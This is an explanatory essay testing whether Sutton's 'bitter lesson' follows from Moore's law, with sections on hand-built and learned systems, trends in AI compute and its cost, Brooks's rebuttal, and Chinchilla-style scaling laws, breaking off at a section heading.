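# Moore's law and the claim that growing computing power favours statistical learning methods

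## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published it in 1965, and people now also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the cost of computation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the law has become the basis for arguing that as computation gets cheaper, programs that learn from data will in time overtake programs that rely on hand-written knowledge. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued from raw computing power decades earlier, but the best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The essay's title is now the usual name for its thesis.

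### Hand-built systems and learned ones

A hand-built system is a program for which people write the rules, features or facts about its subject. To build an expert system, the classic example, programmers interview a specialist, say a doctor, and turn the answers into rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". The program then chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. Chess programs traditionally had a hand-written scoring formula. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) sets out the simplest version, in which a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and the score of a position is one side's total minus the other's. A player who has given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn is one point down. A better formula adds terms for unprotected pieces, mobility and the exposure of the king, and somebody who understands chess has to think of each one.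 In computer vision, researchers used to specify which patterns a program should look for in an image, such as edges or SIFT features, which describe small patches in a way that lets the program match them at another size or angle.

In statistical learning, the programmer writes a model with adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) and a procedure that sets those numbers from data or experience.

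Spam filtering is a small-scale example of the difference, because Graham (2002) tried both approaches in *A Plan for Spam*. He first spent about six months writing software to look for individual signs of spam. Early progress was easy. Checking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages.

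Then he took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. If a word occurs *b* times in *S* spam messages and *g* times in *L* legitimate ones, its spam probability is roughly

p = (b/S) / (b/S + 2g/L)

The factor of 2 tilts the filter towards letting mail through, and Graham kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. A word with 400 occurrences in the spam and 20 in the legitimate mail would get 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. For a new message the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

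P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

The filter sends any message with P above 0.9 to the spam folder. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. Some of its best evidence was things Graham would not have thought of, such as the string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

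The comparison is informal, since it covers one man's mail and Graham gives no final score for his full set of hand-written rules. The learned system also relied on human judgement, because he chose the factor of 2 and the limits on p by trial and error. Computing power had little to do with the result. A computer of 2002 could easily count the words in 8,000 messages, and the learned system's advantage came from the data and a sound way of combining evidence. The example shows what a learned system is, but it is not evidence that growing computing power favours such systems.

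A learned system can also be as narrow as a hand-built one. Graham's filter, for example, only sorts mail. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it: as computing power grows, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts how proteins fold, but the program still benefits from working only on proteins.

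### Compute, and what Moore's law measures

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) performs 10²¹ FLOP.

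Training sets a model's parameters, and running the model means using it with those parameters. The spam filter is trained by counting words, and running it on a new message takes about 45 operations once the program has looked up the fifteen probabilities. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also separate the two stages. In Sequoia Capital's podcast conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that these models' parameters never change during conversations with people. When computation gets cheaper, developers can use more of it in either stage, to train the model for longer or to do more calculation for each answer.

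Moore's own claim was more modest than the use people now make of it. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, each the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. The count doubled every year, and he extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reproduces the passage in which he called the rate over the longer term "a bit more uncertain". In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which reduces the growth over ten years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. The law also became a target that chip makers planned their work to meet, which is one reason not to treat it as a law of nature.

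Moore's law describes the number of components per chip, but what matters for AI is price-performance, the number of calculations per dollar. Sutton accounts for this difference by appealing to Moore's law "or rather its generalization", an exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation.

### Sutton's argument

The essay, dated 13 March 2019, rests on four observations about seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

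Sutton's explanation is that researchers mostly work as if their computers will never get faster, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Sutton grants that researchers could in principle add knowledge and also use the extra computation. In practice, he thinks, time spent on one takes time from the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. The first two reasons concern researchers and would hold however powerful computers were. He offers no measurements for any of the three, and he chose the cases himself.

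Search means finding an answer by generating and testing many possibilities. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a program that tries sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies for several turns ahead, scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula, and picks its move on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. On a faster machine, the program can look further ahead and play better using the same formula, without learning anything.

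"Learning beats symbols", a common shorthand for the bitter lesson, is narrower than what Sutton wrote. He names two methods that scale, search and learning, and search can be entirely symbolic. A chess program works on explicit positions under explicit rules, and the founders of symbolic AI thought of search as the way such programs solve problems. Sutton counts Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as a victory for general methods, although learning played little part in it. Deep Blue also judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them from expert knowledge of chess, as the science writer Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay. Sutton himself later blurred the distinction between symbolic methods and human knowledge. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he contrasted search and learning, which the field once called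 "weak methods", with "human-enabled systems like symbolic methods". The essay's own contrast, between general methods and human knowledge of the subject, is the better one to test. Under that contrast, the claim that cheap computation favours statistical learning is only half of the thesis, and a success for pure search supports the other half.

Some readers take the thesis to mean that scale is all anyone needs. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes this hard reading from a soft one, on which methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton does not hold the hard reading. In the conversation with Sequoia Capital, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He also does not require a program to start from nothing. The vision systems he praises have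 convolution built in, so they apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, and this design draws on human knowledge about images. It is harder to say whether the human writing that language models train on also counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton's answer is that these models both support the lesson and count against it.

### Five premises

Written out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

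1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper.
2. AI research gets to use the cheaper computation.
3. Learning methods keep improving as they use more of it.
4. Hand-built systems do not improve with it, or improve less.
5. Neither data nor algorithms become the binding limit.

If all five hold for long enough, a learned system that starts out worse than a hand-built one will match it at some amount of compute, called the crossover point, and then outperform it.

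Premise 1 would fail if price-performance stopped rising, or if each doubling took markedly longer than the one before. It would not fail just because components stopped shrinking. Nielsen lists other ways to make computation cheaper, including chips designed for one kind of work and chips built in layers, and he guesses that another millionfold gain may be possible over the next few decades. A millionfold gain is twenty doublings, which would take forty years at Moore's revised pace, so this is a bold guess given that he also expects the trend to slow.

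Cheap computation helps a laboratory only if it can buy the chips, power them and write software that keeps them busy. Several years of falling prices without growth in the compute behind leading AI systems would therefore count against premise 2. Laboratories can also get more compute by spending more money. If larger budgets accounted for most of the growth in compute, premise 2 would hold, but Moore's law would explain little of that growth.

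It would count against premise 3 if a learning method's errors stopped falling while still far too high for the method to be useful, even though experimenters kept adding compute and supplied enough data and a large enough model. One such failure would be weak evidence, because the premise concerns a whole class of methods and another method might keep improving. Strong evidence would require every known learning method to fail in this way on the same task.

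Premise 4 compares learned systems with hand-built ones, so evidence that learning improves cannot establish it alone. Testing it requires running the hand-built system on the faster machine as well. If that system gains as much as the learned one, the premise is false. The result can be hard to interpret. Shannon's program, for example, improves with a faster machine, but the improvement comes from the search, while the hand-written formula stays the same. A fair test would run two programs with the same search on the same machine, one with a scoring formula that people wrote and one with a formula learned from games, and then speed up the machine for both.

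A task on which more compute brings almost no improvement until somebody collects new data or thinks of a better method would count against premise 5. Nielsen offers two possible examples. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave, were close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) but became workable once researchers built in the known symmetries. The other example is factoring whole numbers, where by Nielsen's account better algorithms have contributed far more than Moore's law. The physics case is more damaging because the solution depended on human knowledge of the subject. Danilo Rezende, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, suggested in the same exchange that the bitter lesson applies mainly where such knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

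### The long run and this year's work

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred, and that even if the claim is true, it does not show which approach will work best over the next five to ten years.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a learned system needs a thousand times more compute to match the best hand-built one. That is about ten doublings, or twenty years if compute doubles every two years. A researcher with a two-year project will see only one doubling, so the hand-built system is the right choice for that project even if Sutton is right about the long run. Sutton accepts this in his second observation, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have badly beaten the approach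 of AlphaZero in 1997. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself.

A prediction without a date also cannot be proved wrong, because whenever a hand-built system is ahead, a defender can reply that the crossover has not come yet. The prediction becomes testable if we measure how fast compute grows and how much each kind of system gains from it, since those rates together imply a date. It also helps to say which tasks the claim covers. Nielsen gives the examples of operating systems and pocket calculators, which run on explicit instructions and still do now that learned models write program code. He thinks it unfair to exclude them as "not AI", since that would define AI as whatever people have trouble programming by hand. But a calculator's complete rules are known and short, so a learning method has nothing to add, and the dispute is only interesting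 for tasks whose rules nobody can write out in full.

The essay advises researchers to build in only the general methods by which a program can make its own discoveries. This is sound advice for someone who accepts the five premises and cares where the field will stand in twenty years, but it is much weaker for someone with a product due next spring. Sutton has since claimed less about the future than many who cite him. He told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that what held for seventy years need not hold for the next seventy.

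## How fast computing power for AI has grown, and why

Premise 1 concerns the price of computation, and premise 2 concerns how much of it AI researchers get to use. Four different quantities have grown exponentially: the number of transistors on a chip, the calculations a chip performs per second, the calculations per second that a dollar buys (price-performance), and the compute used in the largest training runs. People often defend both premises with a single curve labelled "Moore's law", even though price-performance has taken roughly six to eight years to grow tenfold and training compute has taken about a year and a half.

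### Transistors per chip

Moore's 1965 argument was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads its fixed costs more thinly, but past a certain number, a manufacturing defect becomes so likely to ruin the chip that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 Moore traced this growth to three causes: larger chips, smaller components, and designs that wasted less of the space between components. He thought designers had nearly used up the wasted space, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980, which is growth of 41% a year. Nearly all the components on a modern chip are transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, so people now state the law in transistors.

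Having more transistors does not in itself make a chip run faster. For about thirty years the two went together because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge a transistor stores per volt, and frequency is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, voltage can be lowered by the same factor, and each transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Since power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, the power per transistor is multiplied by (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4, or about one half. The new chip therefore has twice as many transistors,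 each switching 40% faster, and uses no more power than the old one.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch off properly, and at much lower voltages current leaks through it all the time. With the voltage fixed, a transistor that shrinks and runs 1.4 times faster uses as much power as before ((1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 1), so a chip with twice as many of them uses twice the power and overheats. Manufacturers largely gave up raising frequencies, and ordinary processors have run at a few gigahertz (billion cycles per second) ever since. But transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to do more calculations at the same time.

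Neural networks suit such chips. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and a chip can work out each number in the result without waiting for the others. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed for video games, have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Later GPUs also have tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, and Google designed its own chips, called TPUs, around the same operation.

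Developers also began to use less precise numbers. Computers commonly store a fraction in 32 bits (zeros and ones), but neural networks still learn well when most of the arithmetic uses 16 bits, or even 8. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI hardware and models, notes that longer formats need more storage and computation, and that developers moved to shorter ones as new hardware supported them. The savings are large because the size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. When one chip was too slow, developers connected thousands into a cluster and divided the training among them.

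### Speed per chip and price-performance

After these changes, a chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. In Epoch AI's list of machine learning hardware, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 performs 9.3 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 19 trillion at 16 bits. The Blackwell Ultra of 2025 performs 80 trillion at 32 bits and 2,500 trillion at 16 bits. The 32-bit speed grew about ninefold and the 16-bit speed about 130-fold, and most of the difference comes from tensor cores. Epoch's average growth rate for 16-bit speed is 36% a year. When it launched its hardware database, Epoch put the growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year, before the gains from tensor cores and lower precision.

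A faster chip may also cost more, which reduces the gain in performance per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300, from the same Blackwell Ultra generation, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch. By Epoch AI's measure it has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is growth of a little under 50% a year, based on only two products.

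For a broader estimate, Epoch AI divided the 32-bit speed of each of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 by its price. This ratio doubled every 2.46 years, growing 33% a year. Among the 26 models used to develop milestone machine learning systems, it doubled every 2.07 years, growing 40% a year. The two rates are not statistically distinguishable, and Epoch suspects that part of the gap reflects laboratories buying better GPUs over time. It considers the doubling time of about 2.5 years more reliable.

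The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is higher, at 49% a year with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers had paid, in constant 2025 dollars, and then fitted a growth rate to the results. This measures what the average dollar bought, so a better chip that few people buy hardly affects it. Three years is a short period, though, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

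The 49% figure has other limitations. It is based on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real programs rarely reach, and on the price of the chip without the server. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Epoch also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision counts as no faster. The 49% therefore understates the gain in operations per dollar for a developer who has moved from 16 bits to 8.

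Premise 1 holds on all these estimates. Computation for AI has kept getting cheaper, and a dollar has bought between a third and a half more calculations each year.

### Compute in the largest training runs

Since about 2010, the compute used to train AI systems has grown much faster than Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The early rate is based on only 19 systems, but it suggests that for nearly sixty years researchers got more compute mostly because computers improved rather than because budgets grew.

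In December 2026, Our World in Data used Epoch AI's database to put growth in the computing power used to train AI models at roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the best-known training runs of 2012, for the University of Toronto's image-recognition network AlexNet, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so the largest known run is about two billion times bigger.

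Epoch AI tentatively attributes the speed-up to the small size of experiments around 2010 compared with the computers already available to researchers. When deep learning turned out to improve with scale, developers quickly closed this gap by adding a few more GPUs at a time. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, and around 2018 growth among the ten largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year.

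The recent trend is harder to determine because about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. But the highest compute estimate in the database grew only about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-6 Astra. Either growth at the top has slowed or the database is missing a larger training run.

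Chip sales provide a second source of evidence on premise 2. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. This figure covers new chips for every use, including answering users' questions, so it does not measure the size of any one training run.

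Set side by side, the rates look like this:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Forecast for the years after about 1980 | 1.41× | 6.6 years | Moore in 1975 |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | Chips released 2016–2025 | 1.36× | 7.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.33× | 8.2 years | Epoch AI |
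| Price-performance, GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 1.40× | 6.9 years | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 5.8 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, notable models | Since 2010 | 4.3× | 1.6 years | Our World in Data |
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 1.4 years | Epoch AI |

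### How much of the growth comes from cheaper chips

The compute in a training run is a product:

compute = (peak calculations per second per dollar) × (dollars of hardware) × (length of the run) × (share of peak speed achieved)

When quantities multiply, so do their yearly growth factors, and the logarithms of those factors add up. The share of growth that comes from price-performance is therefore the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total. Take 37% a year for price-performance, a value between the 33% for all GPUs and the 40% for those used in machine learning:

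ln 1.37 / ln 4.3 = 0.315 / 1.459 ≈ 0.22

Compute grows 4.3-fold a year, while chip price-performance improves 1.37-fold. Cheaper chips therefore supply about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the hardware together supply the remaining factor of 4.3/1.37, or about 3.1-fold a year. Compute grows tenfold in 1.6 years at the full rate, but would take 7.3 years with price-performance gains alone.

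"A fifth" is an approximation, because the price data end in 2021 and the training data run to 2026. But the share does not change much under other reasonable choices. It is 19% if price-performance improves by 33% a year, and 27% with the newer estimate of 49%. For cheaper chips to supply even half the growth, price-performance would have to more than double every year. Epoch's estimate that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year leads to a similar answer, because 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute.

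Epoch AI has also divided the growth in the largest runs since 2018 into three physical factors. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three factors multiply to about 3.6 rather than the measured 4.2 because data on each factor are missing for different models. Laboratories also paid more for the faster chips, so the 27% does not measure the contribution of cheaper computation.

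Data on whole machines support the split between falling prices and rising spending. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The leading machines' speed grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, in line with the older GPU estimate. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the machines used for the 25 largest training runs.

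The decomposition matters for Sutton's explanation of the bitter lesson, which is that researchers fail to anticipate the computation that becomes available shortly after a typical project ends. Over three years, a researcher with a fixed budget gets about 2.6 times as much compute, while a company that keeps up with the trend of 4.3-fold growth a year gets about 80 times as much. Sutton's description fits the company much better. The researcher waits almost fifteen years for a hundredfold increase, and before 2010 most of the field seems to have been in that position. So premise 2 holds, and has held most strongly since 2010, but the falling cost of computation explains only a small part of the growth since then.

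### Brooks's objection that Moore's law was slowing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. Most of his objections concern human design and the need for data, but one is about hardware. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing down, and that some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. Since the end of Dennard scaling, better performance had also meant higher power consumption. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, so many small robots could not run a trained model, let alone train one.

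A doubling time of twenty years means growth of 3.5% a year. That rate was about right for an ordinary processor running one program at a time, but far too low for the chips that train neural networks. Nvidia's V100, which dominated AI supercomputers when Brooks wrote, came out in 2017 and performs about 16 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 120 trillion at 16 bits with tensor cores. From the V100 to the Blackwell Ultra of 2025, 32-bit speed doubled about every three and a half years and 16-bit speed about every two.

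Whether growth in price-performance had slowed by 2019 depends on the baseline. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* includes a series in which instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold roughly every five years from 1940 to 2014. Compared with that, the 8.2 years for GPUs is a real slowdown. A later AI Impacts series for ordinary processors, which Epoch AI uses for comparison, gives 7.7 years, so by that baseline there was hardly any slowdown.

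Brooks was right about power consumption. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading machines' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, far less than their speed, so their power needs doubled annually. Individual chips also use more power. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's A100 is rated at 400 watts and its successor, the H100, at 700. Brooks also complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the newest networks, and this has become more true. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

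He underestimated how much those companies would pay. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 V100 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 newer chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Colossus was more than 50 times faster than Summit. If budgets had stayed flat, price-performance growth of 37% a year would have produced a machine only about seven times faster.

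Spending more on computing helps Brooks's robots less, however. A battery-powered robot cannot carry a data centre, and one that uses a distant data centre depends on its connection. The computing it can do on board depends on performance per watt. If that improves in small devices by 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured in large machines, a tenfold gain takes nearly eight years.

### Why growth from spending is less durable

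As chips get cheaper, a laboratory with a constant budget can buy more compute each year. Growth from spending requires the budget itself to keep rising, and it stops as soon as the budget levels off. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year, a $100 million run would become one costing over $50 billion after five years and over $2 trillion after eight.

So far, AI developers have been able to fund this growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Developers can sustain this as long as their revenue or outside investment grows as quickly. The cloud companies that build many of the data centres have less room to increase their spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data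 centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on their savings to keep expanding.

Longer training runs cannot contribute indefinitely either. If runs lengthen 1.53-fold a year, a one-month run grows to more than a year within six years, and by then the developer would have done better to wait for newer chips and methods. Without longer runs, the growth Epoch measured in the number and speed of chips would increase training compute about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Lowering precision also has a limit, because once numbers have gone from 32 bits to 8, three more halvings bring them to a single bit.

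Cheaper chips are a more durable source of growth than rising spending, but they also depend on spending. Chip makers pay for each new generation out of sales of the last one, so a collapse in demand would probably slow improvements in price-performance too. Prices could also fall without technical progress if competition cut Nvidia's profit margins, but buyers would get that gain only once.

Electric power may become a limit before money does. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends from 2019 to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. But no existing industrial site uses anywhere near that much electricity, and they expected power to be the main constraint. Developers could partly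 avoid this problem by dividing a training run among several locations.

Up to late 2026, data centre construction had kept pace with a yearly doubling in power. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. At that rate, the figure would reach about 950 megawatts by November 2026, when Epoch AI described the largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips did more computation per watt. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must commit the money long before they know how much revenue the models trained there will bring in.

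## How learning methods turn computation into performance

Companies commit this money because they expect learning methods to keep improving as they use more compute (premise 3). The best evidence for this comes from language models. Researchers have trained hundreds of them at different sizes and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute.

### What a training run does with compute

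A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts from random parameters. For each batch of text, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed. It calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have improved the predictions, then shifts each one a little in the better direction. Developers call this stage pretraining because other kinds of training follow it.

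The loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures a model's error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the word's contribution to the loss. The loss is the average of these contributions over all the tokens. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4.

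More compute can pay for a larger model, which can represent finer patterns, or for more text, which also means more updates. At half a million tokens per update, a trillion tokens allow two million updates. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

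### The best split between model size and data

Chinchilla came out of an attempt to find the best balance between N and D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, "I really like" has many reasonable continuations. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training. Together they make up the reducible loss.

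Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute. Choosing N then determines D, since D = C/(6N), and a larger model has to make do with less text. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The left side is proportional to what the laboratory would gain from a 1% larger model, and the right side to what it would gain from 1% more text. At the best split the two gains are equal. The condition also means that N^a grows in proportion to D^b. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

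N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Both error terms shrink in proportion to N^(−a), so

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. The exponent is then 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70.

That estimate was slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fit had implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the other two methods in the same paper gave about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the error arose because they had set up the fitting program incorrectly, which made it stop too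 early. With the new values the exponent is 0.178, and ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. The refit also implies that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, each a little over threefold for every tenfold increase in compute.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in computing to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text, partly because of a flaw in how they measured short training runs. Developers normally make the parameter updates smaller towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team used the same fixed schedule for all models and measured losses partway through, before the updates had shrunk. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted their estimate of how fast data should grow.

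DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which followed the old split, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the refitted formula, its limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13. A 1% increase in data would have helped it almost three times as much as a 1% increase in size. For Chinchilla, which used about the same compute, both terms are 0.08, and its split is almost exactly the best one. The better split lowers the reducible loss from about 0.18 to 0.16. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the size of the largest models of the time.

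Many developers now deliberately depart from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reducing the loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text costs more to train to the same loss, but it is cheaper to run, and running a model with millions of users can cost more than training it.

### Why steady gains need exponentially growing compute

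In a power law like this one, multiplying the compute by a given factor always removes the same share of the reducible loss that remains:

| Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss left, original fit | Reducible loss left, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 70% | 66% |
| 100 | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 29% |

Each cut of a third in the reducible loss requires a tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that adds the same amount of compute every year will therefore progress more slowly over time. To make the same proportional progress each year, it has to multiply its compute by the same factor each year, which is why the claim about learning depends on something like Moore's law.

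How quickly loss falls depends heavily on how fast compute grows. On the refitted values, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Training compute has grown an average of 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate the halving takes 2.7 years. A laboratory with a constant budget, whose compute grows only because price-performance improves by 37% a year, would need over twelve years. Both figures assume that the laboratory finds enough text and that its methods stay the same.

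So far this supports premise 3. The curve falls more and more slowly, so returns diminish sharply, but its only lower limit in the formula is E.

### The loss curves of 2022 to 2026

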